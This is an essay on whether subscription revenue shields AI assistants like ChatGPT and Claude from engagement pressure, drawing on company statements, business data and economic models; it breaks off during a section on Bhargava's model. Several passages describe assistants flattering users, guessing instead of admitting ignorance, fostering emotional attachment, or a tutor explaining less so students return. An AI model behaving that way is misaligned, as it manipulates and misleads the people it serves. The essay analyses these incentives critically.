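# Whether subscription revenue frees AI assistants from the pressure to maximize engagement

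## How AI assistants are paid for and what engagement pressure means

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, writes code and holds conversations. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company pays for the computing behind every answer (the inference cost). Companies recover that money by selling advertising, selling subscriptions or charging by use, and several do all three.

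How an AI assistant is paid for may affect how it behaves. Social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers, so they earn more when people scroll for longer. An assistant funded by subscriptions might avoid that problem. A columnist in The Japan Times complained in August 2025 about how much chatbots flatter their users, but still considered the subscription model healthy because it leads companies to make their products as useful as they can. The columnist feared that advertising would end this. The reasoning is plausible, but subscribers can leave, so a company that depends on their fees also has reason to keep them coming back.

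### Who pays for which assistant

Advertisers can pay to appear in or beside a conversation with an AI assistant. Users can pay for a flat-rate subscription, a regular fee that does not rise with use, although the company may cap how much a subscriber gets. Customers can also pay by use, usually per token, a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Many of these customers are software developers who build the model into their own products through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Business contracts often combine a fee for each employee with a charge for use. Most consumer assistants are also freemium, meaning that the majority of people use a free version and some upgrade to a paid one.

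Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, lists both flat and usage-based prices. A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month, while developers who use Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, pay $20 for every million tokens it writes, or very roughly 750,000 words. A subscriber who gets more than a million tokens a month from Opus therefore pays less than a developer would for the same text. The list price is not Anthropic's cost, but each additional answer to that subscriber costs the company something and brings in no further fee. This is why flat-rate plans have caps and are not entirely flat. People who keep hitting the cap can pay for extra use or move up to a Max plan at $100 or $200 a month.

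ChatGPT carried no advertising for its first three years. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI brought its Go subscription to the United States at $8 a month and announced that it would soon test ads (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The test began on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it included only logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers, while Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education remained free of ads. Because Go subscribers pay and also see ads, AI assistants can't be neatly divided into subscription products and advertising products.

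ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly, reaching an annual rate of $1 billion in revenue by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It has also promised always to keep an ad-free paid tier, and it denies optimizing for the time people spend in ChatGPT, as the trade site CMOtech reported.

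Anthropic has never sold an ad. In October 2026 it filed the registration document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found income from metered use and subscriptions in the filing and no sign of an ad tier. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic rules out sponsored links next to conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placement that the user did not ask for. Part of its reasoning is that ads would reward it for the time people spend with Claude and for how often they return. Anthropic adds that it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit this policy.

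Other companies put ads in their AI products before OpenAI did. Microsoft has supported ads in its assistant Copilot since September 2023, when it was still called Bing Chat. Google, which also sells a premium version of Gemini, began testing ads in May 2025 in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* gives both dates and reports that the search start-up Perplexity launched ads in November 2024, then seemed to shelve them. Meta has long earned nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so it can gain from an assistant that keeps people inside those apps even where the chat window shows no ads.

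### How many users pay, and how much of the money is theirs

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In early December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, which Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculated as roughly one payer for every twelve users. The company had reported 50 million subscribers in February, but that number covered only consumer plans, while the December one includes business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief, reports another nine million paying business users in February. Adding them gives about 59 million payers among 900 million weekly users, or 6.6%, against 8.3% in December. The paying share has risen, but by much less than the apparent doubling of subscribers suggests. The total presumably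 includes subscribers to Go, who still see ads, so the share of users who pay for an ad-free plan is probably smaller still.

Anthropic's revenue figures are the clearest. In the first nine months of 2026, it took in $26.3 billion (79%) from metered use and $6.9 billion (21%) from subscriptions, according to Sacra. Subscriptions include business plans, so the consumer share must be lower than 21%. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months brought in 74% of that period's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, about $230 each. A comparable split for OpenAI is hard to find. The company lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based APIs as its sources of income, and puts advertising revenue at $1 billion a year.

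Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence of what a firm would do if it depended on $20 consumer subscriptions alone. Anthropic can turn down advertising at fairly little financial cost because it has a small consumer audience and a large business selling tokens to companies. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that the research firm Emarketer expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini.

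Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many of Anthropic's customers pay by use and make no multiyear commitment. They can therefore leave by sending fewer requests, whereas subscribers keep paying the fee until they cancel, even if they don't open the app.

### Why free users matter to a company without ads

Companies offer ad-free assistants to free users mainly because some of them will subscribe, even though each message costs money to answer and earns nothing. In a February 2026 Forrester poll of 409 users of AI answer services, 83% said they would stay on free tiers despite ads and only 6% said they would switch to a paid one. The sample came from an online panel and Forrester did not weight it, so the numbers are rough. But even 6% of several hundred million people is a large business, and people who have stopped using the free version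 are unlikely to buy the paid one.

Free users also produce data that the company can use to evaluate or improve its model, such as ratings, rephrased questions and abandoned conversations.

A company without ads may also start selling them later. People who began using ChatGPT daily in 2024 saw no ads and may never have paid, but they were part of the audience of about 900 million weekly users that OpenAI could offer advertisers when it began testing ads in February 2026. By August, OpenAI was letting free users send unlimited text messages, according to *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free version (Bonifacic, 2026). Unlimited messaging is easier to afford when it comes with ads. Forrester predicts that Anthropic will also introduce ads as costs rise. That is a guess, but a free audience is valuable even to a company with no plans to sell ads, because it could decide to sell them later.

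### Engagement, retention, churn and sycophancy

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it in time spent, messages sent or days active. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The same users had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried, a reminder that engagement often rises because people find a product useful, though the message count alone cannot separate usefulness from habit.

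Retention is the share of people who remain after a given time, and it matters whether those people are users or paying subscribers. If 100 people open free accounts in January and 40 of them are still sending messages in April, user retention over three months is 40%. OpenAI's 50% figure shows how easily retention and engagement can be confused, because it is unclear from the notes on method whether the average counts people who had already quit as zeros or leaves them out.

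Churn is the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period, usually a month. If a service starts March with 1,000 subscribers and 50 cancel before April, its monthly churn is 5%. The revenue a seller loses from a cancellation depends on how long that subscriber would otherwise have stayed.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If someone asks for thoughts on a plan for a café whose rent exceeds its expected sales, a sycophantic assistant praises the concept and suggests names. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic, long before ChatGPT carried ads.

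Engagement pressure is any incentive to raise engagement, whether or not the extra use benefits the user. Possible responses to it include sycophancy, ending every answer with a tempting question, and sending notifications.

### Longer sessions, more visits, another payment

Session length, frequency of use and subscription renewal can vary independently, though people who argue about engagement often treat them as one thing. A student may talk to an assistant for five hours the night before an exam and cancel the next morning. A cook who asks for one measurement conversion every day spends almost no time with it and may never cancel. Many people pay for months for an app they have forgotten about.

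The difference matters because each way of charging rewards a different one of them.

| Who pays | A longer session | Another visit | Another payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | More chances to show ads | More chances to show ads | Depends on the advertiser, not the user |
| Flat-rate subscriber | Higher computing cost, same fee | Higher computing cost, same fee, perhaps a stronger habit | The whole of the income |
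| Customer who pays by use | A bigger bill | A bigger bill | Follows directly from use |
| Nobody yet (free version without ads) | Higher computing cost | Higher computing cost, but a chance to sell an upgrade | None until the user upgrades |

A flat-rate seller therefore has a fairly strong reason not to encourage long sessions, since they cost money and earn none, at least until the subscriber reaches a cap. Visits cost money too, but a subscriber who never visits will probably notice the charge at some point and cancel, so the seller may want people to come back often and leave quickly. OpenAI's statement that it does not optimize for time spent applies only to session length, so a company could abide by it fully and still work hard to bring everyone back the next day. Anthropic defines engagement as both time spent and frequency of return, but it does so in an objection to ads and does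 not ask whether subscriptions might also reward frequent return. The usual count of weekly users has the opposite bias from a measure of time, because it ignores how long people stay. In OpenAI's data a person is active after sending a single message in seven days, so one short question counts as much as a week of constant use.

### How the pressure can reach the model

An assistant can become flattering without anyone intending it. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant partly by asking people to compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well a person would rate any given answer. They then have the assistant produce many practice answers and adjust it toward those that score highest. This trains the assistant to give raters what they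 like, which is mostly also what helps them. But if raters lean even slightly toward answers that agree with them, the reward model will pick up that preference and further training can strengthen it. Developers can also train on user signals, which are any traces of ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, a further message or a return the next day. This process works the same way whether the user pays $200 a month or nothing.

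Companies also use reactions to choose between finished versions through A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product and compare how they behave. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the versions themselves. AI assistants have enough users for these tests to detect very small differences. Suppose a million people get each version and about half of each group return the following week. Chance will typically shift the gap between the groups by only about 0.07 percentage points, so a version that raises the return rate by 0.2 points stands out clearly. A two-week test measures session length and return visits well, but a monthly subscriber may not face a renewal in that time, and an annual subscriber almost certainly will not. Even a team that cares only about renewals therefore has a practical reason to judge new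 versions by how many people come back. If flattery brings people back, the flattering version can win before anyone knows whether it sells subscriptions.

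## The main views on whether subscriptions remove the pressure

Whether a subscription protects users from flattery depends on what it rewards the company for doing. Some people think a company paid by its users can only make money by helping them. Others think it makes money by getting users to renew, which habit or flattery might achieve as well as help does. Still others think the source of the money matters less than what users like, what rivals offer and which numbers a company chooses to track. Several of the best-known statements on the question come from companies defending how they made money at the time.

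### Payment aligns the company with the user

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took this position before his company sold ads. At Harvard in October 2024, he said that he hated ads and that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, as Tubefilter recalled in *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). He planned for rich people to keep paying for subscriptions so that everyone else could use ChatGPT for free.

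Anthropic set out a fuller argument in February 2026, when it explained why Claude would stay free of ads. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and other possible causes. An assistant with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. People can usually pick out sponsored links in search results, but they may not be able to tell whether a recommendation in a conversation has a commercial motive. They also reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine.

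Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they would still give it a reason to increase engagement, while "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one." It also expects limits on ads to loosen over time as advertising income becomes part of revenue targets and product decisions. It grants that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies could reasonably decide differently.

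Subscriptions remove the advertiser's influence. If Anthropic has no advertisers, nobody is paying it to recommend a particular mattress to someone who can't sleep. Anthropic goes further and concludes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer."

Nick Turley made the case for subscriptions in August 2025, as head of ChatGPT, on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast *Inside ChatGPT* (2025). "We don't care at all how much time you spend in the product," he said. He said that OpenAI's incentive was to solve people's problems, and that those who really liked the product would subscribe.

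Rachitsky asked Turley about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn that April. Turley answered with a saying usually credited to the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." He argued that a company's incentives help you work out whether its product's bad behavior is a bug or a design choice. He considered the flattery a bug because, he said, OpenAI had no incentive to maximize engagement.

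He repeated the argument a week later to Alex Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* (2025), saying "the product is free, and if you like it, you subscribe." He felt that in social media, the business interest conflicted with the right thing to do. He said that ChatGPT had begun to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions, and that OpenAI could do this because it gained nothing from the extra time. An advertising company would lose money on every break, while a company that charges a flat fee saves computing costs when a user leaves. The reminders are therefore poor evidence about whether OpenAI wanted that user back the next day.

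Turley told both interviewers that OpenAI adopted subscriptions because it needed a way to turn away demand when its servers couldn't keep up. The $20 price came partly from a four-question survey he posted on the chat platform Discord. Aligning the company with users was not the goal, but he came to see the alignment as a happy discovery.

If payment does align companies with their users, governments might want to push more companies to charge users. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024) propose a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, with subscription income exempt. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can too easily move profits to low-tax countries. The tax is meant to change how companies earn money, and any revenue it raises is incidental.

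Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a company selling targeted ads has to keep people on its platform for long periods, and that material which provokes outrage or envy does this well. They say subscription revenue depends instead on "the sustained quality of content and user experience." They don't expect competition to solve the problem, because the harm would continue if regulators split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and all three kept selling ads. Their proposed tax on digital ad revenue would at first apply only to revenue earned in the United States. If all of ChatGPT's $1 billion a year in ad revenue came from there, OpenAI would owe about $250 million.

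Their evidence comes from platforms that sell ads, such as Facebook during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and YouTube after it changed its recommendation algorithm in 2015. They don't compare these platforms with similar ones funded by subscriptions, though Acemoglu has also worked with other colleagues on a formal model of the choice between ads and subscriptions. Acemoglu and Johnson's proposed tax would not apply to a service like Substack, which offers some writing free without ads and sells access to the rest. ChatGPT was funded in much the same way in April 2025, when it produced the best-known case of sycophancy in an AI assistant, so the tax would not have applied to it either.

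### Renewal takes the place of attention

In his answer about time, Turley also told Rachitsky that OpenAI's retention numbers were exciting and that retention "is actually the thing we look at." He was happy if people were still using ChatGPT after three months or so. He was talking about users in general, not just paying subscribers. Rachitsky had heard that about 90% of users remained after one month and 80% after six, but Turley would not confirm the figures.

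That same week, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It did track how regularly people came back, and took frequent returns as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. Critics reject that inference, even if they accept that OpenAI has no interest in long sessions. People also return out of habit, or because they enjoy hearing that they are right.

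A subscriber who stops using Claude will probably cancel eventually. Anthropic blames advertising for giving companies a reason to care how often people return, but selling subscriptions may well give Anthropic the same reason.

This could make an assistant worse without anyone at the company wanting it to. Companies with large consumer products commonly use A/B tests to decide whether to release an update. OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes software for such tests, in September 2025. It is hard to measure whether an answer really helped someone, and much easier to measure whether that person came back. An update could therefore pass the test because it made the assistant more likely to:

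- agree with a user who is mistaken;
- add another question or offer when it has already given a full answer;
- guess when it doesn't know, so that the user doesn't go and ask a rival;
- encourage people to treat it as a friend or partner;
- recommend its own paid plan when a competitor offers the same feature for free.

A tutoring assistant might even explain slightly less each time, so that the student had to keep coming back.

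Subscriptions don't reward all of these behaviors equally. An extra question at the end of an answer makes the session longer. That gives an advertising company room for another ad, but it costs a flat-rate seller money unless it also helps build a habit. Promoting the paid plan and guessing may be more tempting for a subscription company, which competes with rivals for the same monthly fee. Flattery and emotional attachment could be profitable under either model.

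Better answers also bring people back, and for many updates that may be the main reason the numbers improve. An A/B test is only used to accept or reject a change that somebody has already made, so any one test has limited influence on the model.

Turley did, however, connect the model's personality with user retention. He credited a third of the improvement in ChatGPT's retention to work on the model itself, including making it better at common tasks and adjusting how it talked. He credited another third to features such as search and memory, and the rest to ordinary product changes such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. These were loose estimates, and he didn't separate the effect of personality from that of competence.

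Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI the week it began testing ads. In an essay that DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she cites reports that the company was already optimizing for daily active users. She infers that it probably did so by making the model more flattering. She meant this as a warning about advertising. But if the reports are right, OpenAI was doing this while subscriptions were still its main source of consumer revenue, which is evidence against the view that subscriptions prevent it. The reports are second-hand, though.

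OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in August 2025 is also hard to reconcile with a simple account in which subscriptions align a company's interests with its users'. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, some users wrote that they had lost their only friend. OpenAI quickly restored it for Plus subscribers. Turley told Heath that this kind of attachment was an unintended side effect. He also said that overall usage was growing well, so OpenAI was apparently not responding to a decline. Even so, it restored a model that some paying customers had become attached to and wanted back.

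### Users, rivals and metrics matter more than revenue

OpenAI fixed the sycophantic update by changing training and measurement, while its sources of revenue stayed the same. It wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." Turley said that the company now measured sycophancy with every release. This suggests that the problem starts with people liking agreeable answers, a preference that can enter training through their ratings whether or not they pay. Someone who trusts subscriptions could reply that OpenAI acted because flattery earned it nothing. That is hard to check, because public embarrassment over the update also gave the company a reason to act.

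Competition can have a similar effect. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge AI, blames a popular leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. According to *Sycophancy*, a set of notes on podcast interviews, Chen thinks voters skim for about two seconds and choose the flashiest answer. Developers can then climb the rankings with emojis, bold text and longer answers, even if the answers contain more made-up claims. They accept this because the rankings affect sales to businesses. If Chen is right, a company with no advertisers and no consumer subscribers would face the same pressure.

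Chen also describes spending 30 minutes with Claude on an email that didn't need improving. He says a model that prioritized his productivity would have told him to send it. This is only one anecdote, but it involves an assistant that didn't show him ads. Chen's company sells human-made training data to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in criticizing quick votes by random users. He still praises Anthropic as principled, which fits the idea that a company's choices matter more than its funding.

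If so, a company should be able to choose well even while selling ads. OpenAI claims to have done that. The advertising principles that OpenAI published on January 16, 2026 say that:

- advertising must support the company's mission and make AI more accessible;
- ads do not influence answers, and are always separate and clearly labeled;
- advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI never sells users' data to them;
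- users can turn off personalization, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan;
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI also planned to keep ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from conversations about health, mental health or politics.

OpenAI's promise about the time users spend closely resembles the one it made five months earlier, when it had no ads. Turley had said the company's business model was the reason it didn't care how much time users spent. OpenAI then changed the business model but repeated the promise. Either its indifference to time spent never depended on subscriptions, or the promise is now harder to keep.

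The way OpenAI sells ads may also make long sessions less valuable than they are on social media. OpenAI says that by August 2026 most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. An advertiser who pays for clicks gains little from long, idle conversations, so OpenAI may be more tempted to steer people toward shopping than to keep them talking. That would be closer to Anthropic's worry about the sleepless user than to the usual worry about screen time.

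It's too early to say whether the separation between ads and answers will last. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them, but this was the company's own assessment after about six weeks. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. That could mean many things, some of them harmless, but it is the kind of expansion Anthropic predicted. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override them. She points out that Facebook once promised users a vote on policy changes, then dropped the votes.

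The strongest argument for ads is that they give people who can't pay for a subscription access to AI. By February 2026, Altman was defending ads in a reply to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. He wrote that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," whereas OpenAI also wanted to reach billions of people who couldn't pay for subscriptions. He said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States (*'So clearly dishonest'*, Tom's Guide, 2026). Only 3% of US households paid for AI for personal use, according to *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026).

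Economic theory gives the access argument some support. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single platform that chooses its service quality, number of ads and prices. In the model, ads can pay for useful service to people who would get none if the platform sold only subscriptions. Some other users are worse off, including people on the ad-free plan, who can end up paying more for the same service because ads make the cheaper plans a worse alternative. But ChatGPT had a free version for three years before it had ads, so the practical question for OpenAI is how good a free version it could afford to keep offering without them.

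Widening access may justify some engagement pressure, but it doesn't remove it. Hitzig accepts that ads aren't immoral and can help fund access, but she rejects the idea that the only alternative is to exclude people who can't pay. She suggests a surcharge on businesses that use AI to do work people once did, which would subsidize everyone else, much as US telecom companies contribute to a fund that keeps rural phone service affordable. If a company does sell ads, she would give an independent board binding authority over how it uses conversations for targeting. Another of her proposals would place users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its members. These proposals assume that a company's own promises are not enough to contain its incentives.

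### Where the views part

Most of this disagreement turns on questions of fact:

1. Does charging users remove the incentive to capture their attention, even in theory? Acemoglu and Johnson expect subscription revenue to follow quality. That may hold only under certain conditions, for instance if people can tell a helpful product from one that is merely hard to put down.
2. Is a subscriber who uses an assistant more worth more to the company? If frequent users are no less likely to cancel than occasional ones, the worry about renewal loses much of its force. If they do stay longer, the company has to weigh the extra fees against the extra computing.
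3. What changes when customers pay by use, or when an employer pays? Charging by the token could restore the interest in long sessions that Turley said OpenAI didn't have. An employer, on the other hand, may not want to pay for its staff to be flattered.
4. Did newspapers, streaming services and apps stop chasing engagement when they began to charge? They have been selling subscriptions for much longer than AI companies have.
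5. Does flattery bring people back? If they soon tire of it, a company that wants renewals should want to get rid of it. If they don't, every kind of company has a problem.
6. Do users' reactions shape the models themselves? A company might track return visits on a dashboard and never use them to train a model or to choose between versions.
7. How did OpenAI tune ChatGPT before it carried ads? Turley called the flattery a bug, and the company's decisions from that period may show whether the pursuit of growth contributed to it.
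8. Do assistants with different sources of funding behave differently today? If Claude flatters people less than assistants that carry ads, subscriptions might be the reason, but so might the way Anthropic trains it.

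## What economic models predict when a platform charges instead of advertising

Of the several formal models of how a platform's source of income affects its design, *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) gives the clearest support for subscriptions. In its model, platforms that sell attention usually make their services addictive, while platforms that charge a fixed price don't. The result depends on users seeing addictive features as a drawback, and they may not see flattery that way.

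### Why a fixed price discourages addictive design

Ichihashi and Kim call a service more addictive if it is worth less to the user overall but makes each further minute more rewarding. Infinite scrolling may have this effect, since people might prefer an app without it but find an app with it harder to stop using. Habit can have the same effect if people who have used a service a lot need more of it to feel equally satisfied. Requiring personal data can too, because users give up some privacy when they join but the service can then tailor itself to them.

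In the model, each platform first chooses how addictive to be. The user sees this, decides which platforms to join, and then divides a limited amount of time among them.

An ad-funded platform earns more the longer people use it. Addictive features make joining less attractive, but joining is a yes-or-no decision, so the platform loses nothing as long as the user still joins. A platform without rivals therefore keeps adding such features until any more would make the user refuse to join, or until the user has no time left.

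The functions that Ichihashi and Kim use for their charts illustrate the effect. If one unit of time is an hour, a user with plenty of time spends 42 minutes on a service without addictive features and has a net benefit of 15 points, after subtracting the value of the time spent. An ad-funded monopolist makes the service more addictive until the user spends a full hour on it and has no net benefit.

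If the same monopolist carries no ads and charges a fixed price to join, extra minutes earn it nothing, and anything that makes the service worse lowers the price the user will accept. It therefore removes every addictive feature, the user goes back to 42 minutes, and the price is 15 points. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that a company could charge a price to commit itself to a less addictive design. The user still gains nothing, because the monopolist charges the full value of the better service.

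In the model, users pay once, when they join, so the platform never has to persuade them to renew. The model also compares platforms that only sell ads with platforms that only charge users, whereas most AI companies offer both a free version and a paid one.

### Why users may still do better with a free service

Competition doesn't reliably make ad-funded platforms less addictive. Suppose a user has only 30 minutes to spare. A single platform gets all of that time without addictive features, so it has no reason to add them if they cost anything to build. Two platforms can each take minutes from the other by becoming slightly more addictive. Both do so, the total stays at 30 minutes, and the user ends up worse off than with one platform. The platforms can lose too, since they may spend money on features that cancel each other out. In some cases they would all earn more if they agreed to limit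 how addictive they are.

The problem arises because people use several services at once. If each user could join only one, the platforms would compete to be worth joining and would drop the addictive features. Competition can also help when users have plenty of time, because a platform that becomes too unpleasant loses them to rivals.

The table shows the user's net benefit in points, worked out from the same functions for someone with 30 minutes to spare.

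| | Free, with ads | Paid, without ads |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 14.3 | 0 |
| Two platforms | 11.2 | 9.5 |

The user is better off with the two free services, even though they are somewhat addictive and the two paid ones aren't. This is partly because addictive services make extra minutes more rewarding, so a user who drops one free service gets a lot out of spending the saved time on the other. Each free platform therefore has to offer more to keep the user. Paid platforms face a weaker threat of users leaving, so they can charge more.

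Ichihashi and Kim prove that free services leave users better off than paid ones whenever two or more platforms compete for a fixed amount of time that users have no better use for. The early version of the paper, *Addictive Platforms* (2021), finds the same for a market with many platforms, if users give up more for each additional minute than for the one before. It also finds this for a single platform whose users have little time, as in the top row of the table.

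The early version also considers users who underestimate how addictive a service is. Competing ad-funded platforms exploit this mistake, doubling the addictiveness when time is scarce and users notice only half of it. In the 30-minute example, the benefit from two free services then falls from 11.2 points to 2.8, while two paid services still provide 9.5. Subscriptions therefore look better when people make this mistake. These users still see addictiveness as a harm, so a platform that charges can raise its price by removing it.

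### When ads mislead people about what they buy

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) also favors subscriptions, but for a different reason. In its model, ads can mislead people about the advertised products.

Each ad gives the user a good or bad impression of a product that may or may not suit them. Sophisticated users know how often an unsuitable product makes a good impression, while naive users underestimate this. In one of the paper's examples, the product suits half of all users, and the ad makes a good impression on 70% of that half and 30% of the rest. After a good impression, a sophisticated user puts the chance that the product is suitable at 70%, while a naive user who thinks ads never mislead is certain of it. After a bad impression, the sophisticated user's estimate is 30% and the naive user's is 23%. Averaged over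 everyone who sees the ad, the sophisticated estimate stays at 50%, but the naive estimate rises to about 62%.

Advertising therefore raises total sales only among naive users, so they are the users worth showing ads to. If the platform must choose between ads and subscriptions, it chooses ads when they are misleading enough. It then shows so many that sophisticated users leave, while naive users stay because they think the ads are useful. If it can also choose how misleading the ads are, it picks the ones naive users misjudge most.

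Naive and sophisticated users are both worse off with ads than with subscriptions. Naive users buy too much of the advertised product, and the seller responds to the extra demand by raising its price, which sophisticated users pay too. But subscriptions leave users no better off than they would be without the platform, because the platform charges them the full value of its entertainment.

Offering both ad-supported and ad-free plans makes matters worse. Once a platform can sell ad-free subscriptions to sophisticated users, it no longer loses them by showing naive users a lot of ads, so it advertises in some cases where it would otherwise have charged everyone. Much the same happens when the platform can combine fees and ads in one plan. ChatGPT's mix of plans looks similar, though whether it does the same harm depends on how misleading its ads are.

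Acemoglu and colleagues get similar results when several platforms compete. They also show that a tax on digital ad revenue can make users better off, which lends some support to the tax that Acemoglu proposed with Simon Johnson.

The model is less useful for judging engagement pressure. In the model, everyone who joins the platform spends the same amount of time on it, so the platform can't gain by keeping people longer. Even naive users are assumed to know exactly how much they enjoy the platform's entertainment. If they could misjudge that as well, a platform that charged them would have a reason to make its service seem better than it is.

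### How much people mind ads

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, ads cut into the entertainment users came for. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, measured how much people mind this in practice. They ran an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension hid most ads for one group. The share of ads in what this group saw fell by 82%, but the time they spent on Facebook over six weeks rose by only 6%. The researchers cite a nine-year experiment covering all kinds of Facebook users that found a similarly weak response.

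For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads chosen for somebody else. These users clicked on fewer ads, and in the long run they spent 13% less time on Facebook. Some people apparently value ads that match their interests.

The researchers then used these results to simulate an ad-free Facebook that charged a subscription. It earned about as much as the real one, but users were worse off, mainly because the fee drove away many people who would have accepted ads. When the simulated users could choose between the two versions, about 17% paid, and the overall results hardly changed.

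Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hold the quality of Facebook's content constant in their simulation, so it doesn't test whether charging would lead Facebook to improve its product. They note that earlier research, including some of their own, found that pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favor toxic content. No one in the experiment paid a fee. The researchers asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up Facebook for four weeks and assumed, based on other research, that they would pay 5% of that amount to keep it. The simulated subscription income depends heavily on that percentage.

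The experiment is therefore better evidence about access to a product than about its design. It supports the view that a fee excludes people who would accept ads, which is the argument Sam Altman made for ads in ChatGPT.

### Two models of AI services

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an AI service that decides whether to include an ad each time a free user asks a question. An ad earns money immediately, while an ad-free answer earns nothing at first but gives the user a better experience, which makes them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company should show an ad only when it earns more than the future income it puts at risk. In simulations with 500 users, a company that put ads in every answer earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. Stronger rivals give the company more reason to omit ads,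 because users can leave more easily.

In the main model, subscribers never cancel. The company collects the fee forever and makes no further choices about how to treat them, so the model leaves out a large incentive to retain subscribers. In the simulations, income in the next period counts for 95% as much as income now, which makes a permanent subscriber worth 20 periods of profit. If 5% of subscribers left every period and never came back, each would be worth only about 10 periods of profit.

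In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues do let subscribers cancel and return to the free version, and those who have had more good experiences are more likely to stay. But the company in the model still gives all subscribers the same ad-free service. It can't choose between a candid answer and a flattering one, or between a complete answer and one that invites another question. Zhang and colleagues can therefore show when ad-free answers are a good way to win subscribers, but little about what a company would do to keep them.

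In an example from Ji and colleagues, an AI company that sells only subscriptions provides useful service to the half of users who value quality most. If it adds ads to its plans, it can also serve the next 25%. Users between the 25th and 67th percentiles in how much they value quality gain from the change, while the top third lose, including the top 15%, who see no ads but pay more.

A limit on advertising can be better for users than a ban or no limit. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the heaviest advertising destroys 90% of the service's usefulness. A moderate limit gives users 18% more total benefit than a ban and 55% more than unlimited advertising. Even with ads this harmful, some of the ad revenue pays for service that users want.

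In this model, users choose a plan only once, so there are no renewals either. They also know how good each plan is, so the company can sell them a worse assistant for less money, but it can't make a worse assistant feel better and charge more for it.

### When users like what harms them

Bhargava (2023), in *If It’s Enraging, it is Engaging*, drops the assumption that everyone dislikes addictive design. In this model, a more addictive platform gives some users more satisfaction, though it may harm them in the long run, and gives the rest less satisfaction.

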